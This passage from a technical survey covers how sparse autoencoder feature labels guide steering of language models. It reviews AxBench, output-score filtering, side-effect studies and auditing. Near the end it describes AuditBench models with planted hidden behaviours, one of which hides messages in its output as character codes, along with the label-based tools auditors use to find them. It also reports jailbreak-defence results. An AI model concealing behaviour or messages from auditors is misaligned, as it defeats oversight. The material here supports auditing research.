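Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, turned the procedure into a product. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes its first version, a desktop interface for Llama 3 8B. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* introduced a later API for that much larger model. To find features, a developer typed a phrase such as "formal writing style", and the software compared it with the feature labels and returned the ten closest matches, according to Goodfire's *Accessing Features*.

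Goodfire also offered two alternatives to searching the labels. Contrastive search found features by comparing two sets of examples. With Auto Steer, the developer described the behaviour and the software chose the features and their strengths. Goodfire said it built Auto Steer because finding the right features at the right strength was a challenge in a model that large, so the company did not think reading labels was enough.

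Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024) makes the commercial case for steering. It argues that steering a feature can adjust conciseness by degrees, while a prompt can only ask for it or not, and it charts how mean response length changes with steering strength. A business with ten customer segments could adjust a few features for each one instead of maintaining ten prompts. Goodfire called this "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning", but conceded that steering cannot teach a model new facts. By February 2026 it had deprecated both the interface and the API. The notice gives no reason, so the closure is not evidence that the method failed.

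### AxBench's comparison with prompting

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in January 2025, tests methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model towards it. SAEs were uncompetitive on both tasks. The steering task uses hundreds of concepts, each of which is the label of a feature in one of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2. The SAE method therefore follows the procedure described above, turning up the feature with that label. The other methods receive the label itself or training examples written to fit it.

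For each concept, the steered model answers ten ordinary instructions. Half of them serve to choose the strength and the other half to test it. GPT-4o mini then grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a model that chants the name of the concept gets nothing.

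Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, later reran AxBench's SAE entry and tested a way to filter the features. The table lists their results after AxBench's, all for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
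| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a small number of added parameters. ReFT-r1 learns a direction from examples of the concept. The difference in means is an even simpler method, which takes the average activation on text with the concept and subtracts the average on text without it.

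Prompting scored more than five times as high as the labelled feature at layer 20, which averaged 0.191. An answer scores at least 1 if none of its three grades is zero. So if AxBench combines the grades for each answer before averaging across answers, at least four in five answers steered with the labelled feature got a zero on at least one grade.

The row for the feature that best detects the concept shows roughly how well steering would work with perfect input-side labels, because AxBench used labelled text to find that feature. This feature steered no better than the one with the matching label.

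Louapre tried to reconcile these results with Golden Gate Claude. He found that clamping a feature, as Anthropic had done, worked better than adding its direction, although AxBench had found otherwise for Gemma. His tuned steering did better than AxBench's scores would suggest, but he had picked one promising feature and used hundreds of instructions to tune it.

### Input features and output features

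Arad and colleagues think AxBench's SAE scores were low partly because the benchmark used the wrong features. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary", and spellings of "primary" also top its list of promoted tokens, so anyone searching for that word would pick it. Turning it up moderately does nothing useful to a story that begins "She saw a". At high strength, the model writes "school school school". The feature seems to record that the model has just read "primary", and later layers use that to predict the next word, so turning it up produces words that follow "primary".

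A feature in layer 22 behaves in the opposite way. It promotes "hair", but none of the words that activate it most strongly are among the tokens it promotes. Steering with it at a well-chosen strength changes the story to "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

Arad and colleagues use two scores to separate these roles. Both start from $\ell$, the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most. For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and collect the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are also promoted tokens:

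$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they turn the feature up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the promoted token that the model now ranks highest as the next token. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p \qquad\qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

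Because the vocabulary is so large, the bracketed term is close to 1 for any token with a noticeable probability. The output score is therefore roughly how much steering raises the probability of the best promoted token. Computing the score takes one run of the model per feature and requires no examples of the concept.

They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored highly on both, and steering on those tended to produce words that commonly accompany the promoted ones. For example, steering on a feature for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

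Filtering by output score improved steering. Without a filter, a steered text of up to 20 tokens contained 0.5 to 0.6 promoted tokens on average. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size brought no significant improvement. The filter helped even among features from late layers, where the unfiltered average was about 0.8. Some of this improvement is expected, because the filter and the test both count the same 20 promoted tokens.

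The AxBench rerun is a better test because its judge checks for the labelled concept. At layer 20, the filtered features scored 0.546, nearly three times AxBench's 0.191. But the rerun scored 0.293 before filtering, so the filter improved the score by a factor of only 1.9. At layer 31, it improved the score by a factor of 1.2. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the difference between 0.191 and 0.293. The filtered features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and reached 87% of its score at layer 20. The paper gives the layer 20 figure as 90.7%, which matches a comparison with LoRA instead.

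The comparison with other methods also favours the filtered SAE, because removing a feature removes its concept from the SAE's average, while the other methods have to steer towards every concept in the set. A low output score is a useful warning for someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept, but it does not identify a better feature.

The score can also miss features that work. The tokens most promoted by Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", which have nothing to do with Paris, yet steering on it made the model generate text about the tower. Later layers must be turning the direction into the relevant words. A filter based on promoted tokens would probably have discarded this feature, and perhaps many others in the middle layers.

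### Label scores and steering in 90 SAEs

If input-side labels were a good guide to steering, SAEs with better-scoring labels should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, first posted in October 2025. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an interpretability score, in effect an average detection score, and an AxBench steering score based on 100 of its labelled features.

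They then compared the SAEs two at a time. Leaving ties aside, Kendall's rank correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

where a pair agrees if the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steers better. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In other words, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. Among SAEs with about 520 or 820 active features per token it was slightly negative, though neither of those figures differed reliably from zero.

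Even 0.298 may overstate the link between good labels and good steering. The steering judge looks for the concept named in the label, so a wrong label lowers both the label's score and the steering score. That alone would create some positive correlation, even if features that are easy to describe were no better for steering. However, the correlation compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the better-labelled of two features in the same SAE is the better one to steer.

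Wang and colleagues next selected features by their effect on the model's next token. If $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the model's most likely next token, the measure they settled on is

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\max}^{\text{steered}} + \log p_{\max}^{\text{unsteered}}$$

A large value, positive or negative, means that turning up the feature greatly changes how certain the model is. Unlike the output score, this value does not depend on which token the feature promotes, so selecting by it could in principle keep a feature like Louapre's.

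| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but that figure is the difference in percentage points between two gains over the unselected features. The averages in the table improved directly over the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so some of the improvement may be luck.

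After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.082, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22 ($p = 0.26$). The more interpretable SAE steered better in only about 54% of pairs. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two intervals overlap and averages over fewer features are noisier. But there is little sign that the SAE's label scores add useful information once someone has tested which features affect the output.

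### Agents that choose from activations alone

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) compared detection and steering for individual features. They gave AI agents 20 concepts, including Portuguese, job postings and pharmaceutical dosing, and asked them to find the best feature for each among the 131,072 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agents did not see labels. They wrote up to 64 test passages at a time, looked at which features fired and submitted one feature for each concept. Tan and colleagues compared each submission with a feature that experts had chosen using Neuronpedia.

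Selectivity measures how well a feature separates texts that express the concept from texts that do not. Some of the texts without the concept are deliberately confusing, such as an English passage about Portuguese. The score is $100 \times (2A - 1)$, where $A$ is the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than one without it. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.91 and the experts scored 98.92, which correspond to values of $A$ of about 0.965 and 0.995.

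For steering, a judge rated how strongly the model's answers expressed the concept, on a scale from 0 to 4. The score is the improvement over the better of two controls (an unsteered model and one steered in a random direction), as a percentage of the four points. The best agent on this task, Grok 4.6, scored 31.47, a gain of about 1.3 points, while the experts scored 57.75, a gain of about 2.3 points.

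The agents' features detected the concepts almost as well as the experts' features but had only slightly more than half as much effect on the output. The agents could measure only activations before they submitted, so this gap should not count as poor judgement about steering. The set-up may also explain part of the gap. Some of the expert features came from Neuronpedia's public steering presets, so someone had probably already checked that they steered well. Tan and colleagues also kept the experts' original steering strengths, but set the strength for the agents' features by a rule meant to stop the text from breaking down.

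### Association and intervention

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, offer a mathematical reason for these mismatches. People usually discover features by association, from how their activations vary with some behaviour across ordinary prompts. They then use the features by intervention. To compare the two, Guo and colleagues define the effect of a small edit $\Delta$ as

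$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H)\right]$$

$H$ stands for the model's activations and $F$ for the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how much $F$ responds to a small change in $H$ in each direction.

Ordinary prompts reveal $F$ only at the activations they happen to produce. Imagine that all of these lie on a flat sheet, and that steering pushes the activation off it. Two models could give identical outputs everywhere on the sheet and respond in opposite ways to the push. More formally, take a vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to every difference between observed activations, and an observed activation $x_1$. Replacing $F(x)$ with

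$$F(x) + \zeta^{\top}(x - x_1)$$

changes no observed output, but it shifts the effect of the edit by $\bar{u}^{\top}\zeta$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average edit. If $\bar{u}$ points even partly off the sheet, this shift can take any value. No statistic computed from the observed activations and outputs can then determine the size of the effect, or even its sign.

Guo and colleagues apply this argument to correlations, rank tests and the coefficients of linear probes. It should also apply to input-side labels, because the labelling model sees only passages and activation strengths. Its practical importance depends on how many directions the observed activations cover. In their study, each group contained at most eleven prompts, so nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed range. A label based on millions of tokens would draw on a much wider range, which would weaken the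 argument.

The experiments do not depend on the theorem. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, Guo and colleagues ablated single features and compared two predictions of how the answer's probability would change. One used the gradient, which takes a single backward pass per prompt, and the other used a linear probe fitted to the feature's activations. Among ablations that had some effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance, probably because it used only the last token and so predicted no change for features that fired only earlier in the prompt.

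In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but the broader results were consistent with it. On new prompts, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients.

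This suggests searching the labels for a shortlist of features to steer with, then ranking them by gradient. The gradient estimates the effect of small edits, but people usually steer with large ones. Guo and colleagues found that ranking by gradient still beat the probe at strengths scaled to a feature's maximum activation. However, they measured the probability of a known answer, and it is less clear what to take the gradient of when the goal is a tone or a subject in free text.

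### Better explanations and better combinations

The kind of label can make a difference. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that passages give a misleading picture of a feature because repeated phrases crowd out the topic. A text has one topic but many small patterns of wording, so the strongest passages often share a stock phrase. Their alternative explains each feature with ten words from a fixed vocabulary, chosen to maximise

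$$p(w \mid d_i)\,\log p(d_i \mid w)$$

The first factor is high when the model's output vector for word $w$ points in the same direction as the feature. The second is higher when $w$ aligns with this feature more than with others, so words that align with every feature score low. Another language model then summarises the ten words as a label. This is close to an output-side label because it is based on the words the feature promotes and not on passages, although Wu, Yuan and colleagues present the method as a way to find topics.

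They used these labels to defend Mistral 7B Instruct against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. A language model read the labels of an SAE with about 65,000 features and selected the features related to safety. Keeping these features switched on cut the success rate of attacks from 81.6% to 73.2%. Features selected in the same way from two kinds of passage-based explanation gave rates of 83.0% and 80.6%, so those explanations brought almost no benefit. This is the most direct evidence that a better label can lead to a better choice of feature.

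The practical gain was small. Removing features labelled as harmful had almost no effect by itself (81.0%) and brought the combined defence to 72.8%. A prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly reached 73.0%. On a test of general helpfulness, the score fell from 6.5 to 6.3 with the prompt and to 5.9 with the combined steering. The chosen labels were also only loosely related to the task. For example, one was "Emergency response and location tracking", based on words such as "phone", "burning" and "smoke".

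Labels can also help clean up a steering vector made by other means. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda made vectors by subtracting GPT-2 XL's activations on one prompt from those on another. They judged each vector by how often the output contained words on the target subject and by how much it worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text. For weddings, the prompts were "I talk about weddings constantly" and the same sentence with "do not" added. They had padded the shorter prompt with spaces, so the vector contained features that fired on spaces. Removing two of these features improved the steering and got rid of stray double spaces in the output.

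Deciding which features to keep was harder. A vector built only from hand-picked features with a clear meaning, such as "weddings" and "constantly", did much worse than the original. Some of the missing effect came from features active on the second prompt, and Conmy and Nanda could not explain why subtracting them mattered so much. For their anger vector, adding only the feature that fired most strongly on "Anger" worked better than adding the full vector. That feature had a clear meaning, both in the passages that activated it and in the tokens it promoted. GPT-2 XL is a small, old model, so these cases mainly illustrate the method. They suggest that it is safer to use labels to remove obviously irrelevant features than to discard every feature without a clearly relevant label.

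Neighbour-based selection deals with concepts that an SAE has split across several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) builds on methods that steer with many features at once. These methods rank features by how differently they fire on good and bad examples of a task and keep the top $k$, which can miss useful features. When Liu, Wang and Zou replaced the lower half of a top 100 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original.

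Their method keeps the highest-ranked features as a core and fills the remaining places with features whose decoder directions are most similar to the core. Each added feature's strength is multiplied by its similarity to the closest core feature, so less similar features have less influence. This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of two models, four ranking methods and three tasks, and in 11 of 12 combinations on the larger Gemma 3 12B. Most gains were below 2.5 percentage points. The largest gain was in making Llama 2 7B less toxic, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

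The gain comes from choosing similar features, since using random ones in their place made the results worse. The gain also fits with Louapre's finding that extra Eiffel Tower features hardly helped, because one feature can cover a concept as narrow as the tower, while toxicity takes many forms.

Liu, Wang and Zou looked up the Neuronpedia labels of the five features that one method, which does not use labels, ranked highest for reducing toxicity in Gemma 2 2B. Two of the labels were about anger and vulgar language, and the neighbours of those features were about profanity and frustration, so someone searching the labels would have found them. Another feature was labelled "medical test results and their implications", and its neighbours were about punctuation and the names of notable people. Its high rank may be due to a coincidence in the examples, or the label may miss what the feature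 does. Steering on that feature alone would help to show which explanation is right.

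## What steering a labelled feature does to the output

A feature's label gives a rough prediction of what turning the feature up will do. Whether the prediction holds can depend on the steering strength and the prompt. Steering can also change behaviour that the label doesn't mention.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Golden Gate Claude demonstrated steering with a single feature. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering more systematically, using 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. It measured how steering at nine strengths from −20 to 20 affected the model's answers on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, bias and political opinion.

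Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed close to normal for all 29 features at steering strengths between −5 and 5. Outside that range it fell sharply. Ronge and colleagues object that a feature with no effect would also leave accuracy intact, so the test identifies strengths that do little harm but can't show whether steering works at those strengths.

Some features did steer the output within the range, in the direction their labels suggest. Moving "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and "Left-wing political ideologies" lowered it by 47%. But the pro-life feature also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration raised them by only 3.9%. The pro-life feature does not appear to fire on text about immigration, so its label did not indicate this effect.

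The label "Gender bias awareness" was misleading in another way. Turning the feature up raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although a reader might expect it to reduce bias. Anthropic explains that its automatic labels describe a feature's topic, not whether the feature makes the model more or less biased. "Multiple perspectives and balance" did reduce bias, as its label suggests. At a strength of 5, it cut the age bias score by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

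The scores are noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. They steered Claude both while it read the question and while it answered. In a small comparison, prompting had similar side effects to steering. Some of the spillover from abortion to immigration may therefore come from associations Claude already has, which any method of shifting its opinions would trigger.

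### One feature at several strengths

People usually check a label by steering one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, treat this as a single cell in a grid. The columns are positive and negative strengths. The rows are the feature alone, several features together, and a random direction that changes the activations by the same amount.

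Their main example is a feature in Qwen3 1.7B, a small chat model, with the label "AI self-disclaimer". It fires on answers that open with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described the feature's effect, turning it up should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times at each strength:

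| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Variety of words, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Flagged by a standard check for broken text | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

The strengths look large because this model's activations have an average length of about 840 on the text it generates. At +500, the output changed from disclaimers to musings such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that disclaimers and musings are two forms of one direction, and that the label describes only the form that appears at ordinary strengths.

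The Qwen result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. The original label may also have been poor. Given the four answers that activated the feature most strongly, Claude Opus 4.7 described introspective reflection on personal thoughts in two independent runs and mentioned disclaimers in neither. Musing is much closer to that description than to the original label. Even the better label missed how widely the effect applies. Given steered text, Claude described contemplation "applied indiscriminately to any topic", because the musing had spread to recipes and car engines.

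A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gives a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, every answer was written in a collective "we", up from 5.6%, and the text was about as varied as normal. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. The paper says that the "we" replaced the disclaimer, but most answers must have contained both. From the label, one would expect turning the feature down to reduce disclaimers, but not to produce the "we".

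Other features behaved more simply. One with a label about humans creating art made Qwen use more philosophical words as the steering strength rose, with a slight fall at the highest strength. With another, labelled "metaphysical questions", 89% of the texts collapsed into word loops or nonsense at high strength, which made the feature's effect appear to reverse. A search through 50 Qwen features found no further convincing case of a change in form, but it was unlikely to find one because Qwen's text was already becoming incoherent at the strengths that changed its style. It therefore remains unknown how common such changes are.

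### Three features suppressed together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also combined the Qwen disclaimer feature with two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". The three decoder directions are nearly perpendicular, so they are not copies of one another. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Subtracting all three kept the layout of a tomato soup recipe but filled it with invented codes, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)".

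Three subtractions make a bigger change than one, so the size of the change might explain the damage. To test this, they steered with 50 random directions at a strength that distorted the activations about as much as the three features did. Codes appeared in 7 of the 72 texts steered with the three features. The same detector flagged only 6 of the 2,400 texts steered with random directions, and three of those were ordinary phrases in brackets. They also tried five other sets of three features with the same combined size, and none of the 360 resulting texts contained the codes.

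These controls still did a lot of damage, so the original three features are unusual only in the kind of damage they cause. Random directions reduced the variety of words by about a third, and the standard check flagged between 8% and 54% of texts from the other sets of three features, compared with 4% for the original set.

It is less clear that the features need to be combined. Subtracting the philosophy feature alone, at a strength that matched the size of the joint change, produced codes in 1 of 90 texts, and the confidence interval for this rate slightly overlaps the one for the joint change. In Llama 3.1 8B, three features together broke 5 of 24 texts on unrelated tasks, one feature at matched size broke 3 of 24, and random directions of similar size broke none of 120. In Gemma, three features together broke 58% of such texts and random directions broke 2%. The evidence that features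 differ from random directions is therefore stronger than the evidence that three features differ from one.

The paper calls the three features "jointly necessary" for writing sensible content, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. Unlike ablation, they subtracted a fixed amount at every token, even where a feature was contributing nothing. The features were selected because they fire more on introspective answers than on recipes and instructions, so much of the subtraction on a recipe probably pushed the activations to values they would never normally take. Ablating all three while the model writes a recipe would test whether it needs them.

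### Broken text that passes the usual checks

Steering studies often screen out broken text by checking for very short answers, long runs of one character, or one word repeated many times in a row. These checks miss text that keeps repeating the same phrases. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned up the three Qwen features together at a strength of 500, the standard check flagged none of the texts on unrelated tasks. But the ratio of different words to total words in those texts was only 35% of normal, and none met the paper's standard for intact text.

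Another common check asks how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model. For a text of $T$ tokens, this is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{unsteered}}(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

Repetitive nonsense can score lower than a real change of style because it is easier to predict, even though a high value is supposed to indicate nonsense. One Qwen feature produced strings such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", which scored only 1.3 times the normal value, while the musing answers scored 6.8 times normal. The two researchers had fixed a cutoff of twice normal in advance, so the broken text passed and the musing answers failed.

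Counting different words is also not enough alone. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the three features at a strength of 1,000, word variety was 95% of normal, but the standard check flagged 31% of the texts. A study therefore needs both measures and, ideally, human ratings, which they did not collect.

### The same feature on different prompts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured whether a feature has the same effect each time it fires. They worked with three types of SAE for Gemma 2 2B and ablated each feature on up to 64 prompts that activated it. For each prompt $c$, they recorded how ablation changed the model's scores for all possible next tokens:

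$$\Delta^{(c)} = \mathrm{scores}\big(\hat{x} - f_i(x)\,d_i\big) - \mathrm{scores}(\hat{x})$$

Both terms start from the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$, so errors in rebuilding it do not count as effects of the feature. They then compared the changes across all pairs of the $n$ prompts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos\big(\Delta^{(a)}, \Delta^{(b)}\big)$$

If $C$ is close to 1, the feature raises and lowers the same tokens on every prompt. When $C$ was low, the researchers looked for looser patterns, such as effects that stay within a few directions.

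Consistent effects were very rare. One group of features came from a task about which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data, 25 (0.2%) had a single consistent direction. About 19% had a looser pattern, and most of the rest had no clear pattern.

A second group of 239 features came from tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and only three of these had a consistent direction. Such features can still be important. Ablating nine of them together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. A feature that helps with copying has to promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, so a fixed list of promoted tokens can't describe what it does.

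The result for the country task is probably weaker evidence about features with clear labels. The selection method picked 12,900 features from one SAE, about a fifth of its dictionary, and many of these probably had little to do with countries. A feature can also promote different words on different prompts while all the words relate to one subject. Someone steering towards France would presumably accept "Paris" in one sentence and "French" in the next. The low scores are a bigger problem for anyone who needs to predict exact words.

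### Predicting side effects and steerability

Steering every feature on many prompts takes a lot of compute. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict the side effects without steering the model or using the features' labels. The predictions used statistics such as how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles others, how often the feature fires and with which others, and how strongly its direction affects token scores.

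Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistently each feature changed the token scores across texts and how many features in a later layer it disturbed. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual values, and shows what improved on new text when Duan used the predictions to pick features.

| Model | Consistency | Features disturbed | Improvement on new text |
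|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.554 | 0.556 | Both |
| Pythia 70M | 0.590 | 0.613 | Consistency only |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.447 | 0.631 | Fewer disturbed features only |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.396 | 0.381 | Slightly fewer disturbed features |

In Llama, the features with the best predictions disturbed 26% fewer other features, relative to the size of their effect, than those with the worst predictions. In Gemma, the difference was about 4%. When Duan counted opposite effects along the same line as consistent, the correlation for consistency in Gemma fell to 0.028, which is close to zero. The most predictive statistic also differed between models, so a rule learned on one model may not transfer to another.

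A good prediction does not make a feature dependable. The selected Llama features scored 0.220 for consistency on new text, where 1 is perfect agreement. This fits the results of Hoang and colleagues. Duan's main experiments also used a steering strength of 1, while Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature needed about 8 to change answers noticeably. In GPT-2, the advantage in disturbed features had already faded at a strength of 2.

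In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) predicted how strongly a feature must be steered to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features whose decoder directions had many close neighbours tended to need less steering. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between this crowding and the required steering strength was −0.546. Given one easy-to-steer and one hard-to-steer feature from that layer, a predictor based on such statistics would rank them correctly about 82% of the time.

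Prediction was worse elsewhere. At layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was −0.288 and the rate of correct ranking was 61%. At layer 24 of that model, close to the output, there was no reliable correlation. The strongest correlation in Llama 3.1 8B was −0.266. In Qwen3 8B, crowding helped predict whether a feature would reach the threshold at all, but not which of the responsive features would need less steering. In every case, Khan and colleagues had already done some steering before making the prediction, because they first discarded features that barely changed the output.

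Crowding may help because steering one feature also moves its neighbours. The neighbours of easy-to-steer features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the general refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. Duan found that crowded features in GPT-2 disturbed more of the other features, so the easiest features to steer may also have the most side effects. Khan and colleagues did not measure these. Their filter for broken text relied on repeated tokens and predictability, so a model that recycled refusal phrases could have passed it and counted as a success.

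### Faults in the label, the feature and the method

When a steered model does something unexpected, the label may be wrong, the feature may have no simple effect to describe, or the intervention may be too crude. Ronge and colleagues give examples from Llama 3.1 8B that help distinguish these causes.

One feature in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee" but also fires on "coffin". Suppressing it in a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral made the model avoid "coffin" and use words like "casket". The feature is consistent, and a label such as "words containing 'coff'" would have predicted both results. Similarly, a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fires on photographic exposure, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras. Both features have inaccurate labels, and rewriting the labels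 would fix the problem.

Choosing between similar features is harder. More than 150 features across the model's 32 layers have labels that mention coffee, and five of these are in layer 18. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each of the five labels, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés and coffee culture. They then compared how strongly the features responded, after adjusting for differences in scale. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five sets of terms. The labels overlap so much that a clean separation was unlikely, but they still give little help to someone choosing one of the five for steering. Better labels would help if the features respond to different things, but the problem is in the features themselves if the SAE has divided coffee in a way that matches no human distinction.

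For some features, no label that names a subject could be right. For example, one labelled as being about climate change fires on 97% of all tokens. The copying features that Hoang and colleagues studied have a different problem: a label could describe what they do, but not which words they will promote.

Steering the same feature at different strengths reveals faults in the method. A feature for the health effects of coffee made the model name coffee as its favourite drink at a strength of 5, but tea at 6 and 8, and at 8 its grammar also began to deteriorate. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. These are single answers with a fixed random seed, so almost any small change might have turned baseball into soccer. But they show how testing at only one strength could lead someone to reject a correct label.

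A different steering vector can also reduce side effects. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) builds vectors that activate a chosen feature while changing others as little as possible. Overall, these vectors gave a better balance between the intended effect and coherent text than adding the feature's own direction. If a side effect disappears with such a vector, the original steering method caused it. Anthropic did not compare its features with other kinds of steering vector, so the pro-life feature's effect on immigration answers could come from the direction the researchers added or from a link between the two subjects inside Claude.

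## Using labels to search a model for hidden behaviour

An auditor searching for hidden behaviour reads the labels of active features to find out which concepts matter, whereas someone who wants to steer a model starts with a concept and looks for a label that matches it. For example, if features about Russian foreign policy keep firing while a model answers questions about itself, the auditor can ask the model about that topic and look for anything odd in its answers.

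Searching for hidden behaviour demands less of a label than steering does, because the label only has to give the auditor something to investigate. A wrong label wastes some of the auditor's time. The greater danger is that no label points to the behaviour, or that the auditor overlooks the one that does. In tests with planted behaviours, labels have sometimes led automated auditors to something they would otherwise have missed. On average, though, labels have added little, and the best methods that use only the model's text have done better.

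### From activations to a question

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave an AI agent a tool that lists the labels of a model's active features. To build the list, they ran the model on 50 generic prompts, recorded its activations at layer 50, and looked up the labels of the 50 most active features at each token. They used the SAE and labels that Goodfire published for Llama 3.3 70B.

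If each prompt had 40 tokens, the full list would have 50 × 40 × 50 = 100,000 entries, far too many to read. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filters it twice. It first discards features that track grammar or other low-level patterns. It then scores each token on whether its remaining features share a theme, and drops every token that scores below 0.4. Several labels on one subject at the same token are harder to dismiss as noise than a single odd label. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the cutoff by trying several values on 12 models whose behaviour they knew. Lower values let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too many tokens.

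The agent reads the remaining labels, forms a hypothesis and tests it by talking to the model. The filters can remove useful evidence as well as noise. For example, one of the AuditBench models hides messages in its output as character codes, and the first filter might well discard a feature for such codes as low-level.

### Games with a known answer

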